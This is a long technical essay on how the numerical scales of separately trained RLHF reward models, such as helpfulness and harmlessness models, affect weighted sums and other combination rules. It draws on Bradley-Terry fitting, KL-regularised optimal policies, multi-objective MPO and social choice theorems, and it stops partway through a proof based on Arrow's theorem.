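# Combining several reward models: how the result depends on each model's numerical scale

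## How reward models are trained and what their numbers mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers first collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, whose scores predict the annotators' picks. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. Developers often train several reward models, one for each quality they want, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and add the scores together. The sum depends on how much of a difference in quality one point represents on each model's scale, which the comparisons determine only indirectly.

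### Fitting a score to comparisons

The usual link between a choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired trials. It assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing response A over response B, given a prompt x, depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

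The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained two small reward models this way on comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. One model used half of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and the other used half of about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

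### Training the language model against the score

The second step concerns the language model itself, which researchers in reinforcement learning call the policy and write as π. Developers maximise its expected score, minus a charge for drifting away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this step:

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would return only the top-scoring response to each prompt, even where the reward model overrates that response because annotators never compared anything like it.

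This problem has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind a popular shortcut for the whole procedure, derives it by rearranging the objective into a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution:

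π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how scores affect the result. If A scores two points higher than B and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e², about 7.4. A four-point lead multiplies them by about 55. The result therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, not just their order.

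When a language model is trained on a reward model's score r with a KL penalty of weight β, the score affects the optimal policy only through r/β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β, and since developers choose β by trial anyway, the scale of a single reward model's scores is harmless. When the scores of two reward models are added, doubling one model's scores doubles its weight relative to the other, and adjusting β can't undo this because β scales both equally.

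A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-k sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws k responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this moves the output away from the reference policy by a KL divergence of at most log k − (k − 1)/k, a formula that earlier work had taken to be exact. It also shows that the selected response beats a response from the reference policy at most k/(k + 1) of the time. For 16 samples, the two limits are 1.84 and 94%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-k is essentially as good as the best possible policy at trading win rate against KL divergence. With a single reward model, best-of-k uses only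 the order of the scores, so any change to the numbers that keeps the order leaves the choice unchanged.

### Why developers keep the criteria apart

If developers train one reward model on overall verdicts, annotators have to weigh criteria that can conflict, and each annotator may weigh them differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full and is well organized, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second less harmful. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the same pairs independently on helpfulness and harmlessness, so that the tension between the two would not bias either ranking, and trained a separate model for each criterion.

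The developer then has to combine the scores. Wang and colleagues describe the usual approach as adding the raw scores, with or without weights. Such a sum sets an exchange rate between scores, which is how much one must rise to offset a one-point drop in another. With equal weights, the rate is one to one. Annotators did not supply this rate, because they judged one criterion at a time.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

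In measurement theory, an ordinal scale is one on which only the order of the numbers has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because second place comes before third whether the gap is a second or an hour. Applying any strictly increasing function, or monotone transform, to the numbers preserves all the information in an ordinal scale. For example, cubing the scores 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 8 and 27, which are in the same order, although the gaps between them have changed from 1 and 1 to 7 and 19.

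On an interval scale, the differences between values also have meaning. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. The zero and the unit are conventions, and a positive affine transform, which multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, can change both. Fahrenheit, for instance, is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. This conversion keeps equal steps equal but changes ratios. 20 and 10 degrees Celsius become 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. Length has a true zero and is measured on a ratio scale, where only the unit can change, so two metres is twice as long as one metre even when both are converted to feet.

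A scale is cardinal when differences between its values are meaningful. The second step of RLHF already treats the reward as cardinal, because it uses an expected score, which is an average, and averages make sense only on a cardinal scale. Adding several criteria also requires them to share one unit. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a paper on decisions with several criteria, justifies its use of the Bradley-Terry model by noting that an additive value function is on a joint interval scale, where differences express intensity. "Joint" means that the criteria share a unit, though each may keep its own zero.

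### The zero point is free for every prompt

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine where zero lies on a reward model's scale. Adding any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the scores of all its responses leaves the likelihood of every recorded choice unchanged, because c(x) appears in both terms of the Bradley-Terry formula and cancels. The offset can therefore differ between prompts, so a score of 4 on a cooking question and a score of 1 on a legal question do not show that the first answer is better.

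An offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt does no harm in policy training. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates two lemmas from the work on direct preference optimisation, which show that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. In the formula for that policy, the factor exp(c(x)/β) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when dividing by Z(x). The same holds for a plain sum of component scores, because their offsets add up to another function of the prompt. It fails if a developer applies a nonlinear function to a score before adding. Wang and colleagues point this out and therefore first centre each score on a reference level for its prompt.

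Offsets also matter when comparing responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied reward models as filters for training data, keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool of responses to many prompts. They subtracted from each score the mean score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses on HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. The mean helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models they tested.

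The offsets in a trained network therefore evidently carry some information about how good the answers to a prompt tend to be, even though the Bradley-Terry loss leaves them unconstrained. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without a term tying each prompt's mean score to its mean human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the models without the term ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but their selections were 0.118 points worse. Accuracy on pairs, which reward-model benchmarks usually report, would not have revealed this difference in selection quality.

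A developer who wants a reward model's zero to be meaningful has to collect data other than comparisons. For harmlessness, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers also label each response as safe or unsafe. They added a term to the loss that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. This term treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose score is fixed at zero.

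### The unit is the consistency of annotators

The unit is a different matter, because the Bradley-Terry model does fix it. Solving the formula for the gap between two scores gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of annotators who choose A. The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. Stretching all the scores by a factor of two would change the predicted shares and spoil the fit, so each reward model arrives with a definite unit: one point is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds of agreement.

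Suppose that annotators prefer response A to response B on helpfulness 90% of the time, and prefer B to A on harmlessness 60% of the time. The helpfulness gap is log 9, or 2.20, which is about 5.4 times the harmlessness gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. In an unweighted sum, A leads by 1.79 points, and with β at 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by six. If the developer thinks the two differences matter equally, A and B should have tied. The helpfulness gap is larger because annotators identified that difference more reliably.

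*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates how similar Bradley-Terry gaps can correspond to very different stakes. People prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one nearly every time, and they prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice about as often. The two gaps are therefore similar, although the health advice matters far more. The paper also proves that no algorithm using better-or-worse comparisons alone can always find the most preferred language model, because those comparisons don't show which improvements are worth giving up for others. The paper considers trade-offs between prompts under one score, but trade-offs between criteria raise the same problem.

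Low agreement is particularly hard to read. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall tilt of opinion and leave its source open. Apply their model to the 60% above:

- Every annotator might be unsure, and choose B with probability 0.6 each time.
- Six in ten might firmly and permanently prefer B, and four in ten A.
- Two in ten might prefer B while the other eight see no difference and toss a coin, since the form demands an answer.

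All of these cases produce the same data and the same gap of 0.41, but a developer would be unlikely to treat firm disagreement over whether a response is dangerous the same way as indifference. Asking the same annotators twice would help distinguish the cases, because people would contradict their own earlier answers 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second. A "no preference" button would identify those who were choosing at random. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data, but the impossibility result follows from algebra and does not depend on the experiments.

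Other papers reach related results with different models of the annotator. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) adds a temperature to the choice rule, which measures how erratically people choose, and notes that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same number changes no choice probability. The standard Bradley-Terry formula has no separate temperature, so its scores also reflect how consistently the annotators choose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds inattention and default answers, and shows that for any candidate reward, some pattern of defaults reproduces the observed choices. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind would not remove that ambiguity.

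Agreement between annotators seems to track strength of preference to some degree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an audit of HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators grade the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Some annotators' grades helped predict whether a held-out annotator would agree on which response was better. The audit does not establish that the steps between grades are equal in size.

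*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses annotator agreement and response times as signs of preference strength, assuming that people decide faster when they care more or see the difference more clearly. In synthetic tests, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. But it compares these signs only within homogeneous groups, such as one annotator's answers, because some people read faster than others. The same problem arises between two criteria that have different annotators or differ in difficulty, so a good proxy for preference strength within each criterion still doesn't show how to convert one criterion's scale to the other's.

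Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure strength of preference directly. They asked labellers how much they would pay for the better of two responses and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The amounts cluster more tightly around the centre and have thinner tails than the Bradley-Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. The comparison somewhat favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label used in the test, and the payments were hypothetical. The result is still evidence that choices alone recover strength of preference poorly.

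### What else moves the unit

The log-odds reading holds only for a perfectly fitted model, which actual training does not produce. Most preference datasets contain a single comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so the network has to estimate from similar pairs whether people would prefer a response 90% of the time or 60%. Even when the network already orders a pair correctly, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap between the two scores widens. A network large enough to fit every training pair can therefore keep increasing the scale of its scores and become overconfident. Regularisation, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early, limits the gaps. Two teams could fit the same comparisons and agree on the order of every pair, yet get scores that differ by a factor of two.

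Label errors shrink the scale, and they shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. If one label in ten is flipped at random, a true rate of 90% appears as 82%, and the gap drops from 2.20 to 1.52, a loss of 31%. A true rate of 60% appears as 58%, and the gap drops from 0.41 to 0.32, a loss of 20%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models that act as judges. Inconsistent verdicts on nearly equal items average out over many comparisons, but wrong verdicts on clearly unequal items compress the recovered scale and also worsen the ranking. A helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset with different error rates would therefore give different units, even if people felt equally strongly about both.

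### Comparisons that allow the answer "incomparable"

Allowing more answers than a forced choice might recover some of the information that forced choices lose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a single expert give one of four answers about two alternatives: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable because each is better on some objective. They assume a separate utility for each objective. In their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the utility differences across objectives. The chance of "incomparable" grows with the spread of those differences, multiplied by a number for the expert's sensitivity to conflict.

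Their Theorem 3.5 gives exactly which utilities fit the same answers, assuming that utilities are linear in known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. The answers then fix the sum of the objectives, but they fix each objective's departure from the average only up to an unknown factor c, the ratio of the expert's true sensitivity to the sensitivity the analyst assumed. With two objectives, the answers also don't determine which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the departures fit equally well, unless the objectives never conflict.

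Suppose alternative A beats alternative B by 3 on the first objective and loses by 1 on the second. The average difference is 1, and the departures from it are 2 and −2. If the analyst assumes twice the true sensitivity, the factor c is one half, so the departures shrink to 1 and −1 and the learned differences are 2 and 0. The differences still sum to 2 and every answer has the same probability, but the learned utilities no longer show that A is worse on the second objective.

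The sum is still meaningful because the expert weighs the objectives against each other in every answer. Annotators who judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately do not, so we cannot tell from their comparisons how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

The ambiguity affects training whenever a developer weights the learned objectives unequally. Drago and colleagues show that maximising the learned objectives with one set of weights is the same as maximising the true ones with weights that are c times as far from equal. With two objectives and c at one half, a developer who asks for 80/20 gets 65/35, or 35/65 if the labels are swapped. With equal weights, the policy that is optimal for the learned sum is also optimal for the true sum, whatever the number of objectives.

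Drago and colleagues' guarantees for other weights require c to be at most 1, which the analyst can ensure by assuming a high enough sensitivity. With two objectives, every policy found this way is then optimal for some weighting of the true objectives, but the developer may be unable to explore extreme weightings. When c is one half, the developer can explore only the range from 25/75 to 75/25. With three objectives, only weights fairly close to equal are guaranteed to produce Pareto optimal policies, meaning that no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. For less equal weights the guarantee is approximate, and Drago and colleagues concede that it becomes vacuous with more than three objectives.

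## Why a weighted sum changes when one score is rescaled

The simplest way to combine a helpfulness score h with a harmlessness score s is to choose a weight w and train the language model on h + w·s. If someone multiplies every harmlessness score by a positive number a, the sum becomes

h + w·(a·s) = h + (a·w)·s

Multiplying a score by a positive constant has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by that constant. Each criterion still ranks the responses in the same order, but the rate of tradeoff between the two criteria changes.

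### What rescaling does to the trained model

The formula for the optimal policy shows how this affects training. Write Δh for response A's lead over response B in helpfulness and Δs for its lead in harmlessness, with a negative number where A trails. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes the constant Z(x) and leaves

(odds of A over B after training) / (odds under the reference policy) = exp((Δh + w·Δs) / β)

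As before, offsets that depend only on the prompt cancel, and multiplying both scores by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. Changing β cannot undo a rescaling of the harmlessness score alone, because it would also change the odds between responses that differ only in helpfulness, which the rescaling did not affect.

Suppose A is more helpful and B is more harmless. A's total lead is Δh − a·w·|Δs|, which shrinks as a grows and reaches zero at a = Δh / (w·|Δs|). Some factor therefore reverses every conflict of this kind. For example, take two responses and give both criteria a weight of 1:

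| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum with harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With β at 1, training on the original sum multiplies the odds of A over B by e^0.3, or about 1.35. After the doubling, it multiplies them by e^−0.9, or about 0.41. If the reference policy produced only these two responses, equally often, A's share would be 57% before the doubling and 29% after it. Multiplying the score by 1.25 instead of 2 would make the two sums equal, and any larger factor favors B. Rescaling a single reward model doesn't change which response best-of-k sampling picks, but rescaling one model in a sum can. Choosing between these two responses, it would return A before the doubling and B after it.

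Nothing in a test of ranking accuracy would reveal the doubling, because both versions of the harmlessness model order every pair identically.

Rescaling a score can reverse the ranking of two responses only if each response is better than the other on at least one criterion. If A is better than B on every criterion, A keeps the higher weighted sum under rescaling or any other strictly increasing transform, because each difference between their scores stays positive and the weights are positive. The transform can still change the size of the total difference, and so how strongly training favours A.

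### How close real conflicts are to tipping

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen et al., 2026) reports raw scores from the helpfulness and harmlessness models released with *Safe RLHF*. For a prompt asking for a US senator's home address, a response that gives a purported address scores 10.09 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. The refusal has the higher weighted sum unless the weight on harmlessness is less than about 0.22 times the weight on helpfulness.

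Another prompt is a question about Silk Road, an online black market. The response with the correct launch date scores 5.56 points higher on helpfulness than one with invented founders, but 2.21 points lower on harmlessness. If the weight on harmlessness is above 2.5, the response with invented founders gets the higher sum. In a third case, a user wants help with a phishing website. A refusal that offers legitimate help scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal but 6.19 points lower on harmlessness, so the bare refusal gets the higher sum if the weight is above 2.7.

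Any weight between 0.22 and 2.5 therefore gives a sensible verdict in all three cases. Starting from a weight of 1, doubling the harmlessness scores would keep all three verdicts sensible, but tripling them would not. Vu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases probably include fewer close calls than ordinary data.

Vu and colleagues also found that criteria conflicted in 50–60% of the pairs their method selected for annotation from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The share among random pairs is probably lower, because the method favours pairs on which the current policy disagrees with at least one criterion. When the researchers left conflicting pairs out of the training data, the average reward was lower in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tried.

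That average reward is itself an unweighted mean of raw scores, so it also depends on their scales. For Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF, Vu and colleagues' method averages 8.71, against 8.27 for choosing pairs at random. The two methods score 7.66 and 3.79 on the weaker criterion, which implies 9.76 and 12.75 on the stronger one. Multiplying the scores on the stronger criterion by 4/3 would reverse the methods' ranking by average reward. Vu and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each trained model's responses with those of the initial model. Their method won 76.4% of these comparisons and random selection won 66.5%, and these win rates don't depend on either criterion's scale.

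### A weight cannot undo a nonlinear change

Two versions of a reward model can differ by more than a constant factor, for example if their training data contain different shares of wrong labels. Suppose one version of the harmlessness model gives three responses the scores 0, 1 and 2, while another gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. The order is the same, but in the second version the gap between the last two scores is half the gap between the first two.

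Now consider two choices, with each response written as (helpfulness, harmlessness). The original sum prefers (1.1, 0) to (0, 1), by 1.1 to 1. It also prefers (0, 2) to (0.9, 1), by 2 to 1.9. A developer who has only the second version of the harmlessness model might try to recover both preferences by adjusting the weight w:

- The first preference requires 1.1 > w.
- The second requires 1.5w > 0.9 + w, which means w > 1.8.

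The first pair requires a low weight on the step from 0 to 1. The second requires a high weight on the step from 1 to 2, because the transform has shrunk that step. No single weight satisfies both conditions, since it multiplies both steps by the same factor.

The same reasoning rules out every nonlinear transform when helpfulness can take any value. Let f be the transform of the harmlessness score. If two responses tie under the original sum, one leads in helpfulness by as much as the other leads in harmlessness. For the new sum to preserve all such ties, w·(f(s′) − f(s)) must equal s′ − s for every pair of harmlessness levels s and s′, so f must be a straight line with slope 1/w. A weight can therefore compensate only for a positive affine transform of one score.

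### A weight is an exchange rate, which overall comparisons can measure

With a weight of w on harmlessness, one point of harmlessness adds as much to the sum as w points of helpfulness. The weight is measured in helpfulness points per harmlessness point, just as a price may be in euros per kilogram. Switching from kilograms to grams means dividing the price by 1,000. Likewise, a developer who knows that the harmlessness scores have doubled can halve the weight and get the same policy as before.

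Overall comparisons can supply this rate, but comparisons on one criterion at a time can't. If annotators prefer A to B overall in the example above, they value a 1.5-point lead in helpfulness more than a 1.2-point deficit in harmlessness, so w must be below 1.25. If the harmlessness scores are doubled, the same preference implies that w is below 0.625, and the fitted sum still ranks A higher. A weight learned from overall comparisons therefore adapts to the reward models' scales. Each further pair in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless narrows the range of possible weights.

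Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use comparisons of this kind for control problems such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. They describe each outcome by a few measured features, then ask which of two imagined outcomes a person prefers, where the two differ in at most two features. For example, the choice might be between fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown and more under a looser one. In the version that assumes error-free answers, each answer rules out some weights, and the next question is the one for which the remaining weights give the most conflicting results.

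Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the resulting reward functions matched the intended ones better than those a language model wrote directly from a description. Their preference labels came from a known reward function or a language model, so the result doesn't show how consistently people would answer. The method would be harder to apply to written responses, because nobody can set a text's helpfulness and harmlessness independently, as they can the numbers in an imagined outcome.

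In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) take reward functions for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as given and infer each user's weights by asking which of two actual responses the user prefers. The method starts by treating every set of weights as equally likely, then looks for a pair of responses on which the remaining candidates split about evenly, so that either answer counts against roughly half of them.

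Oh and colleagues prove that the obvious way to update on an answer, using the Bradley-Terry probability, need not converge to the true weights. Their weights must add up to one, so misjudging how reliably the user answers can push the estimate towards a single criterion. They instead use each answer only to determine which side of a dividing line the weights fall on. Weights on the wrong side keep a small probability, so one mistaken answer can't rule out the true weights. They tested the method on users simulated with the same weighted-sum model it assumes, which favours the method.

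Knowing which criterion is more important is not enough to set the weights on reward models' scores. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to compare criteria in pairs, checks the answers for inconsistencies and converts them into weights for a scoring rubric. This improved accuracy in predicting preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. Such judgments make sense when each criterion is pass or fail, because the weight then applies to passing. With reward models, there is no exchange rate in "harmlessness matters more than helpfulness" until someone specifies how much of each is being compared.

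### People may not have one exchange rate

A weighted sum assumes that one point of harmlessness is worth the same amount of helpfulness everywhere on the scale. This is sometimes a good approximation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) used community members' choices to estimate weights on several goals for allocating hearts. Life years gained per donor had the largest average weight, 0.37. Language models that could also read participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than the weighted sum did.

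Other evidence suggests that a weighted sum can misrepresent how people combine ratings. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how people turn ratings on several criteria into an overall rating, assuming only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall one. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, their method reduced the estimated error in this relationship by as much as 69% compared with a weighted sum. The gain was modest relative to the noise in individual ratings, so a weighted sum may predict single ratings almost as well even if it misrepresents how people make trade-offs. Kitch and Shah also cite a qualitative study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules.

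The fitted weights can even be misleading about which criterion matters more. Kitch and Shah prove that this can happen when the true relationship is nonlinear and the data cover some combinations of ratings much better than others. For example, a harmlessness weight fitted mostly to mild cases might be far too low for dangerous ones.

People also differ in how they weigh criteria. Kitch and Shah estimated a common mapping from criterion scores to overall ratings for papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Under a simplified model of peer review, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer used that mapping. A weight learned from a group's overall comparisons is therefore a compromise between its members, and another group's comparisons could produce a different weight for the same reward models.

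### Does a search over weights solve the problem?

A practitioner might reply that nobody relies on the raw scales, because developers train several models with different weights and keep the best. If the harmlessness scores had been twice as large, developers would have chosen half the weight for them and ended up with the same model.

Searching over the weights can compensate for a linear rescaling, as long as the search covers a wide enough range. Someone must then judge the finished models, and that judgment determines how much a gain on one score counts against a loss on another. If the developer instead picks the model with the highest average raw score, the outcome again depends on the scales.

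The weight found this way applies only to one version of each reward model. If the developer retrains the harmlessness model and its scores come out 50% larger, the old weight makes harmlessness count 50% more relative to the other scores. If a language model has already been trained with that weight, correcting the balance requires further training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that, with a weak KL penalty, a model trained on one set of reward weights concentrates on the responses that are best under those weights. It then does worse than necessary under any other set that ranks a different response highest.

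The best single weight also depends on the mix of prompts used to choose it. Suppose the harmlessness model's scale is twice as large on medical prompts as on general ones, perhaps because annotators agree more readily about medical risks. If the right weight is 1 for general prompts, it is 0.5 for medical ones. A search for a single weight will find a compromise that depends on the share of each kind of prompt in the test set, and that compromise becomes worse if users start asking more medical questions.

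Cost is another limitation. With five criteria there are four exchange rates to set, and trying five values of each takes 625 training runs.

Some researchers therefore adjust the weights during training. *APEX* (2026), which concerns image generators, argues that fixed weights cannot guarantee balanced progress because some objectives plateau earlier than others. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares outputs sampled for the same prompt. Under GRPO, the score with the widest spread can dominate a sum. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to objectives with more influence on the current update. But unless the method first normalises the rewards or their gradients, a score on a larger scale will also have more influence, so the rule would give it more weight and amplify the effect of the rescaling.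 Neither approach measures how much of one criterion people would give up for another. Constrained training also adjusts a weight during the run, but ties it to a limit that the developer sets.

### An earlier remedy: a separate budget for each objective

The problem was familiar in robotics before it arose for language models, because a robot's objectives may be measured in different units, such as distance and energy. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) demonstrated it with a small bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions that each give a separate reward for two objectives. An agent trained on a standard weighted sum learned to go up with weights of 50/50, right with 90/10 and left with 10/90.

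They then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted sum now chose right in all three cases, including the one meant to favour the second objective. In that case, by the algebra above, the nominal weights of 0.1 and 0.9 had become effective weights of 2 and 0.9, which puts 69% of the weight on the first objective.

Their remedy, multi-objective MPO, extends an algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. It replaces the weights with a budget ε for each objective, which limits how far that objective can move the policy in one step. The algorithm first finds a separate improved policy q for each objective. This policy maximises the objective's expected value, Q, while its KL divergence from the current policy stays within ε. The solution has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF:

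q(action) ∝ π_old(action) · exp(Q(action) / η)

Here π_old is the current policy, and the algorithm sets η so that q uses its full KL budget. If every value of Q is multiplied by 20, multiplying η by 20 gives exactly the same q, and therefore the same KL divergence. In a second step, the algorithm fits a single new policy to all the separate policies. In the bandit problem, it made the same choices before and after the rescaling.

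The advantage persisted in a harder task, where a simulated humanoid had to run fast without using too much energy. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues made the energy penalty ten times larger and trained with a range of weights and budgets, the weighted-sum policies no longer ran well, but the policies trained with separate budgets did. On a task whose objectives mostly agreed, the two methods performed about equally, as expected if rescaling can reverse a preference only where objectives conflict.

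Abdolmaleki and colleagues' results also include some support for searching over weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, a simple benchmark, an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. A weighted sum found eight of the ten best possible trade-offs using 101 weightings. Multi-objective MPO found all ten but used 303 settings, and they expected that the weighted sum would have found the other two with better-chosen weights.

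Separate budgets remove the effect of each score's unit, but not the effect of a nonlinear transform. Compressing the top of a scale still changes the relative sizes of the gaps inside the exponential, and no single η can restore them. The developer still has to choose the budgets. Budgets of 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.002 for harmlessness let helpfulness move the policy further at each step, but they don't specify how much harmlessness the final model may give up for a given gain in helpfulness.

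## Which combination rules survive which changes of scale

A weight can make up for a change in a score's unit, but not for a nonlinear change. Other rules, such as ranking responses by their lowest score or by the product of their scores, give the same ranking under different changes of scale. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking, has theorems on which changes leave each rule's ranking the same. These theorems are about people's welfare, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, note that the same framework fits decisions with several objectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also extends Arrow's impossibility theorem to a single decision maker with several criteria.

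### What the theorems assume

A combination rule takes every response's score on every criterion and returns one ranking of the responses. To specify what the scores mean, a theorist lists the transforms of them that lose no meaningful information and requires the rule to give the same ranking before and after each transform. For example, if only the order of the harmlessness scores has meaning, cubing them must not change the combined ranking. Fewer rules meet this requirement when the list is longer.

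| Changes the rule must withstand | What the numbers can support | Rule available |
|---|---|---|
| A separate monotone transform of each score | Order within a criterion | One criterion decides every conflict |
| A separate positive affine transform of each score | Gaps within a criterion | One criterion decides every conflict |
| The same monotone transform of all scores | Levels across criteria | Weakest criterion |
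| One factor for all scores, a separate constant for each | Gaps across criteria | Weighted sum |
| A separate factor for each score, all scores positive | Ratios within a criterion | Product of powers |

The results in the table also need some other premises:

- There are at least three responses to rank.
- The rule accepts any combination of scores (only positive ones in the last row) and always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
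- A response that scores higher than another on every criterion ranks higher.
- The ranking of two responses depends only on their own scores.

We also assume, for simplicity, that two responses with identical scores tie. The rule then amounts to one fixed ordering of lists of scores, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. If (3, 0) ranks above (1, 2) for one pair of responses, it does so for every pair with those scores. Arrow's theorem, the result in the first row, holds without this assumption.

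### If each score can change separately, one criterion decides

Applied to reward models, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem implies that if the ranking must stay the same under a separate monotone transform of each score, there is one criterion on which a higher score always means a higher rank, whatever the other scores are.

In the proof for two criteria, each response is written as (helpfulness, harmlessness). If the rule ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1), it must also rank (7, 2) above (3, 5). This is because some increasing transform of helpfulness sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 7, and some increasing transform of harmlessness sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 5. Together they turn the first two responses into the second two. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so whenever the criteria conflict, the rule ranks the more helpful response higher. If the rule instead ranks (0, 1) above (1, 0), it favors the more harmless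 response in every conflict.

The rule can't rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) as tied either. If it did, then by the same transforms every conflict would be a tie, so (0, 1) would tie with both (1, 0) and (2, 0.5). Those two would then tie with each other, but (2, 0.5) has to rank higher because it is better on both criteria.

The remaining case is two responses that differ only on the winning criterion. Suppose this criterion is helpfulness, and compare (2, 1) with (0, 1). The first ranks above (1, 0) because it scores higher on both criteria, and (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1) because helpfulness decides conflicts. Therefore (2, 1) ranks above (0, 1).

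The theorem needs three responses because, with only two, a rule could treat every conflict as a tie and still satisfy every premise. The theorem also allows a second criterion to break ties on the first. This gives a lexicographic rule, which orders responses the way a dictionary orders words.

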